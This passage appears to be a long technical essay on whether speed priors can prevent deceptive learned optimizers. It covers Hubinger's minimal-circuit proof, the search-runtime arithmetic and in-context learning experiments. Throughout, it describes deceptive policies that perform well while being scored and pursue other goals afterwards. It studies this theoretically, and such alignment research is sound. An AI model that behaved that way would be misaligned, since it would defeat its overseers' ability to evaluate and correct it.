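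Taken literally, annealing finds the fastest program that fits, which may be a lookup table. The network's size provides some protection, since a network whose weights can hold only 10,000 bits can't store a 21,000-bit table. Colognese also suggests testing the program on other input distributions during training and counting it as good only if it generalizes.

Such tests are very good at catching plain tables. A table of 1,000 parity strings gives random answers for new ones, so its chance of getting 100 new strings all right is 2^(−100). The tests work less well against an unrolled loop, because longer test cases, like longer training cases, only increase the number of copies of the loop body it needs. If we also use the results to choose which program to keep, the tests gradually become part of the training data.

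### Which balance fits the world

A prior should also give weight to hypotheses that are true, and the best-known laws of nature are short but slow to simulate. The equations of the Standard Model of particle physics fit on a page, but simulating quantum systems exactly is hard. Describing 300 two-state particles generally takes 2^300 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists know much faster approximations that give nearly the same results, but Hubinger notes that there is no sign that nature follows them. He concludes that a simplicity prior would predict fundamental physics much better than a speed prior.

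Levin's measure handles this case well. A simulation that takes 2^300 steps adds only 300 bits to the program's length, so the page of equations can still score better than a long list of approximations. A linear penalty of even a billionth of a bit per step would rule out the equations. The 2016 theorem on random sequences does not apply here because it covers only processes whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

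Brains have the opposite balance, with a great deal of memory close to where they use it but slow serial processing. If a neuron needs about five milliseconds to respond and a person reacts within half a second, no more than about 100 neural responses can follow one another in that time. Such a system can store facts easily but carries out long chains of reasoning slowly, so Hubinger regards the brain as strongly biased towards speed. Since people learn complex tasks and generalize well, a speed prior might too.

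He doesn't infer more than this, because brains differ from computers in many other ways and it isn't clear how much of their success comes from the bias towards speed. It also doesn't follow that a speed prior would produce human values, which may depend on a large amount of inherited detail unrelated to speed.

Most tasks for AI systems concern things far larger than particles, such as traffic, markets or conversations, and nobody predicts these by simulating quantum mechanics. Hubinger suggests that speed priors may suit anything that evolved or was designed to save energy, because saving energy usually means computing less. On that view, a strong runtime penalty would do the least harm to models of people and other organisms, and the most to models of physics. He thinks giving more weight to speed probably makes models safer but may also make them less capable, and he is unsure whether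 this is the best way to give up capability for safety.

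## Why the fastest search need not find the fastest program

The planners in the three-way comparison of honest and deceptive programs searched for good actions. A trained program could also search for other programs, test them and hand control to one. A speed prior penalizes total runtime, and the search may account for nearly all of it. The program that ends up in control can then be slow and have time for the reasoning that a speed prior is supposed to prevent.

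### Searching and computing directly

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on how the system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search, because its designer did the searching beforehand. Likewise, a program can play perfect tic-tac-toe by following a few fixed rules, without comparing moves.

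A learned search is a procedure, inside a trained program, that tries out other programs or policies and runs the one it selects. Suppose each input has four labelled strings and a fifth unlabelled string, and the labelling rule changes between inputs. In one input, 0000 is labelled "no"; 0100, 0010 and 0111 are labelled "yes"; and the fifth string is 0110. A program that always checks whether the fifth string contains a 1 computes its answer directly, but it fails when the labels follow some other rule. A learned search might try "starts with a 1", then "ends in a 1", then "contains a 1". The third rule fits all four labels, so the search applies it to 0110 and answers "yes".

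The rule "has an odd number of 1s" would also have fitted, and it gives "no" for 0110. The order in which the search tries candidates determines the answer here, so it acts as a prior. Training produced this order along with the rest of the program, without anyone choosing it directly.

Alignment writers use "meta-learning" for cases where a trained program itself learns from examples, and "mesa-optimization" for cases where a trained model runs its own optimization process, even if it only plans its actions. Neither term implies that the network contains a small agent. The search and whatever it finds both run on the same weights.

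### What a search spends its time on

James Lucassen, whose work on this problem *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* reviews, breaks the runtime of such a search into

n(m + f + l) + f*.

The search tries *n* candidates. For each one, it takes *m* steps to generate the candidate, *f* steps to run it and *l* steps to score the result. It then takes *f\** steps to run the found program once on the input that needs an answer.

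Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidates, and each takes 50 steps to generate, 200 to run and 10 to score. The program it finds also takes 200 steps to run. A second search stops after 500 candidates because it finds a program that works, but that program takes 2,000 steps to run.

| | Search that finds the fast program | Search that finds the slow program |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tried | 1,000 | 500 |
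| Generating, running and scoring them | 260,000 steps | 130,000 steps |
| Final run | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Total | 260,200 steps | 132,000 steps |

The second search takes about half as long, so a penalty on total runtime favours it, even though it ends with the slow program in control. The table counts every test run as 200 steps. If testing the slow program takes 2,000 steps instead, the second total rises to 133,800, which is still the lower of the two. Once the search finds the slow program, continuing reduces total runtime only if the fast program is among the next six candidates. Testing seven more would add 1,820 steps, and the fast program saves only 1,800.

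The speed penalty on the found program is proportional to its share of the total runtime. In the first search, that share is 200 steps out of 260,200, or less than 0.1%. Making the found program ten times slower would lengthen the whole computation by 0.7%, which adds 0.01 bits under Levin's measure (description length plus the logarithm of the runtime). If the program ran on its own, the same slowdown would add 3.3 bits.

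A linear penalty is the same for every step, wherever the step occurs. At one bit per step, the slowdown adds 1,800 bits to the penalty, but avoiding it adds 130,000 bits because it takes 130,000 more steps of searching.

One test run per candidate is also a low estimate. If a search ran each candidate on 20 labelled examples, testing would take about four million steps, and the final run would account for one step in 20,000.

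The penalty does favour candidates that are fast on average. Cutting 100 steps from the typical test run saves 100,000 steps in the first search, while cutting 100 steps from the final run saves only 100. A speed prior therefore favours a search that mostly tries fast programs, or one that stops testing a candidate after, say, 300 steps. Such a limit would exclude the slow program in the example, but whether it saves time overall depends on how common slow candidates are. A single slow one among 1,000 adds 1,800 steps to the testing and, if selected, another 1,800 to the final run. If enforcing the limit takes one step for every ten steps of a test run, it adds 20,000 steps in all, so the search is faster without it.

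Deception needs far less slack than a factor of ten. Take a found program that spends ten extra steps on each run deciding to play along, the number in Carlsmith's example. To replace it with an honest program, the search would have to generate and test at least one more candidate, at 260 steps, in order to save ten. (A real program of 200 steps could not plan anything, of course. Multiplying all the step counts by a billion makes room for planning. If the extra deliberation stays small next to the cost of testing one candidate, the comparison comes out the same way.)

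This trade-off arises in database software. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, can translate parts of a query into faster machine code before running it. According to the manual page *When to JIT?*, translating a short query often takes longer than the time it saves, so running the slower code gives an answer sooner. PostgreSQL therefore estimates how much work each query will take and translates only those above a threshold.

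### When the penalty does reach the found program

If the program keeps what it has found and uses it *k* times, the search costs the same as before but the final run counts *k* times:

n(m + f + l) + k × f*.

In the example, the fast program takes 130,000 more steps to find but saves 1,800 steps on each use, so finding and running it takes fewer steps in total after about 72 uses.

| Uses | Total with the fast program | Total with the slow program | Share of the fast program's runs |
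|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260,200 | 132,000 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 262,000 | 150,000 | 0.8% |
| 72 | 274,400 | 274,000 | 5.2% |
| 73 | 274,600 | 276,000 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 460,000 | 2,130,000 | 43% |

A single long run has the same effect as many short ones. Suppose the search can test its candidates on small examples, in as many steps as before, but the real input is so large that both programs take a hundred times as long on it. Searching and running together then take 280,000 steps with the fast program and 330,000 with the slow one, so the longer search saves steps even if the program is used only once.

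Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, constructs a search that selects for speed on large enough inputs. The search starts from a specification of the function to compute. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs to find ones showing that some program computes that function within a stated time limit. It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the given input, and 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. Its total runtime is at most five times the proven time limit of any such program, plus a multiple of the time needed to calculate that limit, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the input. The constant becomes negligible as inputs grow.

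The constant is enormous, however, because it doubles with each extra bit in the proof. For a proof of only 100 bits, it is at least about 10^32 steps, which would take a machine running a billion steps per second about 3 × 10^15 years. Hutter notes that if the function has to be evaluated repeatedly, the search can save its place in the list of proofs and spend this time only once. He closes by asking whether searching for the programs that are fastest in the limit will typically lead to programs that are fast or slow on inputs of practical size. His own examples suggest slow ones, though he allows that this might only reflect our inability to do better.

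To reuse a program it has found, a network also needs somewhere to store it. A network without memory must repeat the search for each input. It can reuse the program only within a single input that contains many questions, such as 1,000 images to classify using the same labelled examples. A network with memory can keep the program from one input to the next. But memory may also help a deceptive program, which can store its conclusion that it should pretend to cooperate.

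### Hubinger's argument step by step

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger uses the gap between a fast search and a fast program to answer Christiano's question about the smallest circuit for a task. He describes a task *T* as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, the actions available in them, a distribution over starting states, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward for each step. A policy π chooses an action in every state, and its value V_T(π) is its expected total reward. A policy counts as deceptive if a yes-or-no test C(π, x) gives "yes" for at least one state x.

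His first premise is that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit with an average value of at least *B* works by searching for a good policy and then running it. His example is classifying an image according to training data that come with it. People dispute whether the smallest circuit would ever contain a search, but he assumes that it sometimes does.

The second premise is that the set includes at least one task, T_bad, on which the search finds and runs a deceptive policy. Such a policy would do well while the search scores it, then pursue some other goal when the search runs it for real, or later. For the conclusion to be interesting, T_bad must not be a task that calls for deception, such as poker, where players bluff. The search must also consider candidates complex enough to plan.

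Hubinger then merges all the tasks into a single task T*. Its states are those of all the original tasks, labelled so that each state belongs to exactly one of them. Within each original task the actions, transitions and rewards stay as they were, and no action leads from one task to another. At the start, chance picks one of the *N* tasks, each with probability 1/*N*, and then a starting state from that task. The value of a policy on the merged task is therefore

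V_T*(π) = (1/N) × Σ V_T(π),

where the sum runs over the original tasks. If a policy has values of 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7 on four tasks, its value on the merged task is 0.85, which is also its average over the set.

A circuit thus reaches the value *B* on T* exactly when its average over the set reaches *B*, so the smallest such circuit is the same in both cases. By the second premise, this circuit is deceptive in some state of T_bad, which is also a state of T*. The smallest circuit that solves the single task T* to the required standard is therefore deceptive.

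Christiano's intuition was that one could delete the gates that compute whether to behave well and hard-code the answer "yes". This fails here because the circuit has no gates reserved for that computation. It needs general-purpose gates that can run whatever program the search returns. On T_bad these gates carry out deceptive reasoning, but they do useful work on the other tasks, so removing them would ruin the circuit's performance there.

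Circuits even leave the found program some spare computation. A circuit must have enough gates for the final run of the slowest program it needs on any task. If one task requires a found program that runs for 2,000 steps, the circuit has gates for 2,000 steps on every task. On a task that needs only 200 steps, the found program can use the other 1,800 for something else without adding gates.

Hubinger points out that the circuit as a whole is in a sense working on the right problem, since it searches for a policy that does the task well. The trouble comes from the policy it finds. He contrasts this with *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where the danger lies in a learned objective. He concludes only that speed penalties cannot be the entire solution, not that they are useless. Christiano found the argument a reasonably convincing answer to his question,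 but asked whether selecting small circuits was itself at fault.

### How much the proof proves

A commenter on Hubinger's post observed that the proof uses no property of deception. C could instead test whether a policy ever makes an illegal chess move or outputs the number seven, and the proof would still hold. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit performs a search. It would apply equally to a lookup table with one deceptive entry, provided that table was the smallest circuit for the set of tasks.

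The commenter added that the converse also holds. If the smallest circuit for a single task is deceptive, so is the smallest circuit for the set containing only that task. The open question of whether deceptive smallest circuits occur therefore has the same answer for sets of tasks as for single tasks, but the formal result gives no reason to think the answer is yes.

Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made much more general, but replied that the story about search is there to make the assumptions plausible, and that he would be far less confident of similar assumptions about other properties. This is a fair defence, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the two premises. Someone who thinks that small circuits wouldn't search, or that the policies found by a fast search would be honest, can accept every step of the proof and still believe that minimal circuits are safe.

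The merging step shows that deceptive minimal circuits can arise outside the artificial setting where a designer trains one circuit on a collection of separate tasks, because a single varied environment can replace the collection. Hubinger argues that many realistic environments are varied enough to include some learning from examples. The result still concerns an ideal case, because no practical training method finds the smallest circuit.

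Meeting the threshold *B* does not guarantee good performance on every task, because *B* applies to an average. With 100 tasks worth at most 1 each and a threshold of 0.99, a circuit can qualify with a value of zero on one of them. A policy found by the search can therefore openly abandon the task on T_bad and still meet the threshold, and the smallest qualifying circuit would not include extra gates just to prevent this.

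### Why the easy finds tend to be simple

The second premise needs a reason to expect deceptive policies in particular. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger says that the fastest search will be heavily biased towards "reachable" algorithms, which it can find quickly. These are likely to be simple, because simple algorithms are the easiest to specify. He argues that the simplest program for a hard task is a planner with a simple goal of its own. If so, a fast search is likely to return a deceptive program. He cautions that the argument about the simplest program does not carry over straightforwardly to actual machine-learning systems.

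Length matters so much because the number of possible programs roughly doubles with each extra bit. There are 2,046 strings of one to ten bits, and 2,097,150 of one to twenty. A search that tries them in order of length, at 260 steps per candidate, takes at most about 530,000 steps to reach any ten-bit program but may need 545 million to reach a twenty-bit one. Unless the longer program saves hundreds of millions of steps when it runs, a speed penalty favours stopping at the shorter one.

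Trying programs strictly in order of length is a poor way to search, because some programs never finish. Levin's method instead runs all programs side by side. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two algorithms. Running both at half speed until one finishes takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. For all programs, the method gives each program of *l* bits a fraction 2^(−*l*) of the total time. It therefore finds a working program of *l* bits within 2^*l* times the number of steps it takes to run that program and check its answer.

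*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version that counts the time spent creating, running and testing each candidate, which correspond to *m*, *f* and *l* in Lucassen's formula. The search tries a candidate only once the candidate's probability times the current overall time limit exceeds the total of these times. If a candidate starts with a probability of one in a million, the overall limit must therefore exceed a million times that total before the search tries it.

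Ignoring the cost of checking answers, the two programs below show how Levin's method trades length against speed.

| | Short, slow program | Long, fast program |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| Runtime | 2,000 steps | 200 steps |
| Search time before it finishes | about 2 million steps | about 210 million steps |

The search finds the slow program about a hundred times sooner. Each extra bit of length doubles the search time, so the program that runs ten times faster would come first only if it were at most three bits longer than the slow one.

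This search takes runtime into account. It effectively ranks programs by Levin's cost, and it takes ten times as long to get a result from a program that runs ten times as long. But deceptive reasoning barely raises Levin's cost. A prior that heavily penalizes every step can therefore select a search that ranks programs with almost no penalty for the steps deception takes.

The same bias toward short programs offers some protection against memorization. The fast, narrow programs that a speed prior favours tend to be long. The fixed list of neighbouring spheres took 120,000 bits, and no search through programs in order of length would ever reach a program that long. A learned search is therefore more likely than a plain speed prior to return a general rule, but the bias also makes it more likely to return a short planner with the wrong goal.

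The programs that are easiest for a search to reach may not be simple, though. A learned search need not build its candidates from scratch. It could store 1,000 programs that often proved useful in training and try the most successful ones first, in which case a long program is as easy to reach as a short one. A search that improves one program step by step reaches programs similar to its starting point, whether or not they are short. A strong speed penalty should favour informed searches of this kind, because they need fewer candidates. Storing ready-made programs takes up space, so a penalty on circuit size or description length would create some pressure to assemble them from shared parts. That again favours short descriptions, but how strongly is unknown. Hubinger says only that the bias towards simplicity is highly likely.

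*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* makes the stronger claim that speed priors collapse into simplicity priors once models are large enough and tasks varied enough. The argument supports only the narrower claim that the speed prior may not determine which program takes control. The prior still governs the search and penalises slow candidates as a group.

### The simplicity prior has the same defect

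In reply to his own objection, Hubinger says it is unclear whether the problem is special to speed priors, because the simplest search need not use the same criterion of simplicity that was used to select it.

A search that runs programs one at a time in order of length, and returns the first that works, gets stuck if it reaches one that never halts. No general procedure can recognise all such programs in advance, and listing the ones to skip would lengthen the search's code. Levin's method avoids the problem with little extra code by running the candidates side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A ten-bit program that takes a million steps then needs about a billion steps of search time, while a twelve-bit program that takes 100 steps needs about 410,000. So although the search itself is simple, it returns the twelve-bit program, whereas a simplicity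 prior would choose the ten-bit one.

If a learned search weakens every prior, its existence is no reason to prefer a simplicity prior to a speed prior. This reply is less useful to anyone who wants to use a speed prior against deception, because learned search shifts the two priors in opposite directions. A search selected for simplicity gives more weight to speed than the original prior did, which if anything penalizes deception slightly more. A search selected for speed gives more weight to simplicity, which favors the short programs with simple goals that the speed prior was supposed to exclude.

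A prior without this defect would select searches that choose their found programs by that same prior. Hubinger calls the difficulty of achieving this "forwarding the guarantee", and later writers call the property forwarding. Reusing the found program brings a speed prior closer to forwarding, because the program's share of the total runtime grows with every use. In the example, that share was still only about 5% when the prior began to favor the faster program.

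## Whether a fast program would contain a search

Hubinger's proof that minimal circuits can be deceptive assumes that, for some tasks, the smallest circuit searches for a policy and then runs it. But a search takes computation, and a program that already contains the policy can skip it. If speed pressure always removed searches, a fast program could never find a slow program by searching and then run it.

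### Storing the result

In a comment on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked why the fastest program wouldn't just have the policy written into it. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly, he argued, but the direct program would be faster if anyone could find it. People hope speed priors will remove unnecessary computation, such as deception. By the same reasoning, speed priors should replace a search with its result. A program with several tasks could use nested if-statements to identify the task it faces, then run the policy stored for that task.

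How much the program has to store depends on the task. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, with four options each time. If the game always starts from the same position and every move has a fixed effect, the program needs only the best sequence of moves, which takes 80 bits. If chance decides between two outcomes after each move, the program needs a table with a move for every possible history, about 1.1 trillion in all. Shah accepted that such a table might be too slow, but thought that table-like programs built from more abstract rules might be enough to avoid deception.

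If he is right, a speed penalty works better against deception than Hubinger's argument suggests. The penalty then applies in full to every step of a policy written into the program, and the time spent on deceptive reasoning is no longer tiny next to the time spent on a search.

### Too many tasks to store

Hubinger concedes in a footnote to his post that the smallest circuit will probably look like a lookup table at first. A table has to encode more as the number of learning problems grows, whereas a learning algorithm should take constant time per problem. He argues that at some finite number of problems, the table requires a larger circuit than the learning algorithm.

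His example in the comments is finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, roughly a bowl-shaped one. For the infinite set of all such functions, he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. He expects the same for a large enough finite set, partly because looking up an entry in a huge table is slow.

In a small version of the task, the functions are convex, start at zero, and are defined on 1,024 evenly spaced points, with a whole-number slope from −10 to 10 between neighbouring points. There are about 8 × 10^41 such functions, far too many to list in a table. A program can find the minimum of any of them in ten steps. At each step, it checks the slope in the middle of the remaining range and discards the half that can't contain the minimum.

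Some convex functions can be minimized without a table or a search. The minimum of *ax*² − *bx*, with *a* positive, is at *b*/(2*a*), which takes one doubling and one division to compute. Shah had this sort of program in mind when he replied that a table can't work for infinitely many inputs, but that the fastest program would probably still combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. He saw learning at run time as something one does when one doesn't know enough to write those heuristics down.

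The example also supports Hubinger's premise less than it seems to. A search for the minimum of a function returns a number, but his proof requires tasks on which the fastest method searches through policies or programs, which, unlike a number, could plan to deceive someone.

A circuit can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine with about *t*² gates or fewer. Ignoring constant factors, a search therefore takes fewer gates than a table of its results if its number of steps is below roughly the square root of the table's gate count. A plain table of all 40-bit strings, half of them labelled "yes", takes about 22 trillion gates, so a search of up to about 4.7 million steps gives a smaller circuit. A table that only has to hold a million "yes" strings from the training data takes 40 million gates, which lowers the limit to about 6,300 steps. Searching through all 2^40 possible answers one by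 one would take far more gates than either table.

### Where the learner becomes cheaper

In a 2021 post, Carauleanu compares how description length and runtime grow with the number of tasks for a lookup table and for a learner. The table's description length grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while he estimates that the learner's grows only logarithmically. The learner's runtime is constant at first, but a network of a given size can learn only so many tasks, so the network must eventually grow. Its runtime then grows about logarithmically, as he assumes the table's lookup time does. Since the runtimes are similar in the limit, a mixed prior, which penalizes both length and runtime, favors the learner for its shorter description. This argument doesn't apply to a pure runtime penalty, which ignores length.

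The crossover point depends on the exchange rate. Suppose a table stores 200 bits per task and takes 240 steps to look up and run the stored program. Suppose also that a learner is 5,000 bits long and takes 260,200 steps, like the search that found the fast program in the earlier example.

| Charge for runtime | Number of tasks at which the learner becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| Levin's cost | 26 |
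| 0.01 bits per step | 38 |
| 1 bit per step | 1,325 |
| 100 bits per step | about 130,000 |

The two objections to speed priors therefore apply under different training conditions. Strong speed pressure on a few tasks produces a lookup table, which generalizes badly but contains no search. With many varied tasks, a search becomes worth the computation it uses, and it may then select a slow program. Developers can't avoid both problems just by varying the training data, because making the tasks varied enough to discourage memorization also favors search.

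Carauleanu mentions a compressed table as a middle case. A learner has a short description because it compresses what the tasks have in common, but a table might be compressible too. If the table's description also grew only logarithmically, it would be unclear whether the prior favours the learner. He leaves this open. One commenter asked whether the compression method wouldn't itself be a learned algorithm of the kind at issue.

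Gwern uses chess endgame databases to illustrate what such a program might look like. He expects a prior that weighs both storage and time to select a program that stores a few megabytes of results for the most frequent endgames and uses them to compute the rest. Training on many board games should favour a general template that the program adapts to each game. The stored part of such a program may fail on new cases, and its search may return something slow.

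### Stored tasks and general regression

Trained networks show a comparable crossover in experiments on in-context learning, where a network works out a rule from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks a transformer was trained on.

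Each task was a hidden list **w** of eight numbers. Each input sequence contained up to 16 examples, and each example had a random list **x** of eight numbers and a value *y*. The value *y* was the sum of the products of matching numbers in **w** and **x**, plus noise. The network had to predict each *y* from its **x** and the examples before it. The main network trained on 128 million sequences, each with new examples but with a task drawn from a fixed set.

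Raventós and colleagues compared the network with two ideal methods. One stores the training tasks and assumes that **w** is among them. It scores each task by how well that task fits the examples, then averages the tasks, giving more weight to better fits. The other, ridge regression, assumes that **w** can be any list of normally distributed numbers and estimates it from the examples. The stored-task method is the best possible on the training tasks, and ridge regression is the best on new ones.

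With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the stored-task method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it came closer to ridge regression. To locate the threshold between the two, the researchers trained on more sequences without adding tasks. With 16,384 tasks, the extra training still moved the network towards the stored-task method. With 32,768, it moved the network towards ridge regression, even though the stored-task method would have given a lower training error. A smaller network had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

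The threshold for the main setup was about 2^14 tasks, and it roughly doubled each time the length of **w** doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. Weight decay lowered the threshold. Making the small network wider or deeper raised it, so a network with more capacity needed a greater variety of tasks before it stopped relying on stored ones.

A shortage of space is not an obvious explanation, since storing 16,384 tasks takes 131,072 numbers and a transformer with the main network's dimensions has about 1.6 million weights. Raventós and colleagues also tried a version of the stored-task method that blurs each task, as a network might if it remembered the tasks imprecisely. Even with the amount of blurring that worked best for new tasks, this method did worse than the network.

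Unlike in the contest between a table and a search, the input in this experiment doesn't show which task it belongs to, so the stored-task method has to check its whole list against the examples. After 15 examples, checking 16,384 tasks one by one takes about two million multiplications, while ridge regression, the general method, takes roughly 1,300. A speed penalty should therefore favour ridge regression. The stored-task method is also closer to a search, because it scores candidates, whereas ridge regression calculates its estimate directly. A network that changes from remembered tasks to general learning therefore hasn't necessarily begun to search.

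### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such transitions as a trade between two quantities. A memorizing predictor fits the training tasks better, but it is more complex because it has to contain them all. They model a network's output as a weighted average of the memorizing predictor and a generalizing one. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

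γ*N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − log 2 × (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β).

Here *N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. *K*_M and *K*_G are the description lengths of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to networks' outputs.

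They tested the formula on regression, on a classification task, and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. Across 72 sets of results with different network widths, input lengths and task dimensions, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions, and did about as well on the urn task.

The formula explains an earlier finding that a network can learn to handle new tasks and later lose the ability. Early in training *N* is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The loss term grows with further training until it outweighs the complexity term, and the network then memorizes. Adding tasks delays this change more than proportionally. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the number of steps before the change. Adding tasks also shrinks Δ*L*, which delays the change further. Wider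 networks behaved as if they penalized complexity less, and they memorized more.

Neither Raventós and colleagues nor Wurgaft and colleagues penalized runtime, and the formula measures complexity by description length. The experiments support the claim that varied tasks favour general methods, but they can't show how far a penalty per step would move the crossover.

The two groups disagree about what happens when there are very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that training beyond the threshold only brought the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues saw the network drift slowly towards memorizing even at high diversity. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of two thresholds, which could reconcile these results. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a limited number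 of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next symbol depends only on the current one. Below the first threshold, the memorizing circuit forms before the general one can take over. Between the thresholds, the network generalizes first and memorizes later. Above the second, it seems to generalize indefinitely, apparently because it can't reliably store and retrieve individual chains.

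Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing from the data alone. In their model, each document draws its words from one of *D* topics, and each topic is a set of probabilities for *K* words. Memorizing the topics means learning roughly *D* × *K* numbers, which helps only once the training text contains more words than that. With 512 topics and 32 words, that is 16,384 numbers, equal to the number of words in 128 documents of 128 words each. The amount of data needed for the general method depends on *K* but not on *D*, so with enough topics the general method comes first. Trained transformers followed these predictions without any fitted constants. According to the theory, a sufficiently flexible network must still eventually specialize in the training topics if its data and training time are unlimited.

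Other papers also found that task variety matters. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), test error rose during training with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that variety can also speed up training and allow a network to handle tasks that had zero probability in the training data. But in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the competing strategies also helped each other develop, and in-context learning gave way to a hybrid that used both the input and the weights.

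### Whether learners favour simple explanations

If training does produce a learner, the risk depends on which hypotheses that learner prefers. Hubinger expects a fast search to find simple programs. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva et al., 2025) tested whether transformers prefer simple explanations when a complex one fits equally well.

In one experiment, a transformer was trained on two kinds of sequence, in which the next symbol depended either on the last symbol or on the last three. The first kind is a special case of the second, so the three-symbol explanation always fits. Given a new sequence of the first kind, the network still predicted from the last symbol alone. In a regression test, the examples fitted both a rule that used all the input numbers and one that used only half, and the network's predictions were closer to the simpler rule.

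Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A complex hypothesis has more adjustable parts and spreads its probability over more possible sequences, so it assigns less to the one that occurred. For sequences of *T* symbols from an alphabet of *V*, the hypothesis that each symbol depends on the last *s* symbols has a log-probability penalty of about ½*V*^*s*(*V* − 1) log *T*. With three symbols and a sequence of 300, this is about 17 for *s* = 1 and 154 for *s* = 3. The *s* = 3 hypothesis would have to make the sequence about e^137 times as probable to overcome the difference.

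They also gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits". On new inputs where the rules disagreed, its answers matched the simpler rule, copying the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers matched that rule more often.

The preference disappeared when Deora and colleagues trained a transformer only on the complex kind of sequence. The model then predicted from the last three symbols even when one would have been enough. A learner's preference for simplicity can therefore depend on the mix of training tasks. This makes Hubinger's expectation plausible for varied training data but doesn't show that it holds in general.

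*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, for a similar preference. The model read sequences of words produced by random walks on a network of 16 words, arranged either in a ring with 16 links or in a grid with 24. At four bits per link, the ring takes 64 bits to describe and the grid 96. The model needed more text to pick up the grid. Description length may not be the reason, because the test used only two arrangements and they also differ in how many neighbours a word has. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both infers the overall structure and copies transitions it has seen.

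Ordinary training shows a related pattern. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where a more complex rule is favored only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length it adds to the rule. The theory predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as data accumulate. More data can thus rule out a bad shortcut, but can also lead a network to pick up complex, unreliable cues.

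These tests support the idea that in-context learners often favour short explanations. But none of them tests a choice between a short, slow program and a long, fast one, which is the choice that matters for a speed prior, and they don't measure how much slower a program can be before such a learner stops favouring it for being short.

### The case against inner search

*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a post from 2022, disputes that Hubinger's premise holds for real networks. It defines search as evaluating candidates and returning the best. People usually expect search because a short program that looks for good actions can replace a long list of them if computation is unlimited. The post's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order.

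Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is already fixed, with perhaps 50 serial steps and 100 million multiplications and additions per step. The post argues that a search uses operations that could have gone into a better policy, and that gradient descent doesn't reward short descriptions nearly enough to make up for this, so training would probably produce a diffuse collection of heuristics instead. Asked about Hubinger's proof, the post's author replied that the two arguments are mostly independent, since the proof is about what follows if search is the method that takes the least computation.

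A limit on serial steps doesn't rule out every search. A network with the post's budget could test 1,000 candidates in parallel within a single step, using 100,000 operations for each. Models that write out their reasoning also make thousands of passes, so they can try one approach after another. The post exempts from its argument environments with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where heuristics help little. It also exempts goal-directed control without search, such as a thermostat that compares the current temperature with the desired one.

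Much of the discussion under the post is about the meaning of "search". John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses the word for any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution; testing every option is only the crudest such method. He argues that capable problem solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, analogies and abstractions, and rarely compare complete solutions. The post's author would call that kind of thinking "not very search-like", and contrasts AlphaZero, which examines tens of thousands of board positions before a move, with AlphaStar, a system for the video game StarCraft II that probably chooses its actions without comparing many possibilities.

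A speed prior's effect on the found program depends more on that program's share of the runtime than on the number of candidates. If a search tests five candidates at 260 steps each and then runs the chosen one for 200 steps, that run makes up 13% of the total, so a speed penalty has some effect on that program. If the search also spends 50,000 steps generating each candidate, the share falls below 0.1%, as in the earlier search through 1,000 candidates.

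## Proposals for making the speed penalty reach the found program

A prior forwards if the search it selects chooses its found program by that same prior. Lucassen, who worked on the problem in 2022 with Hubinger as his mentor, states this as a fixed-point condition. Among the programs that solve the training tasks by searching through other programs, a prior P gives one the highest weight. That search ranks its own candidates by some prior, F(P). A forwarding prior P* satisfies

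F(P*) = P*.

Pure speed priors and pure simplicity priors both fail this condition, because each tends to select a search that favors the other. Lucassen hoped that some mixture of the two would select a search that uses the same mixture.

### Why a fixed point may not exist

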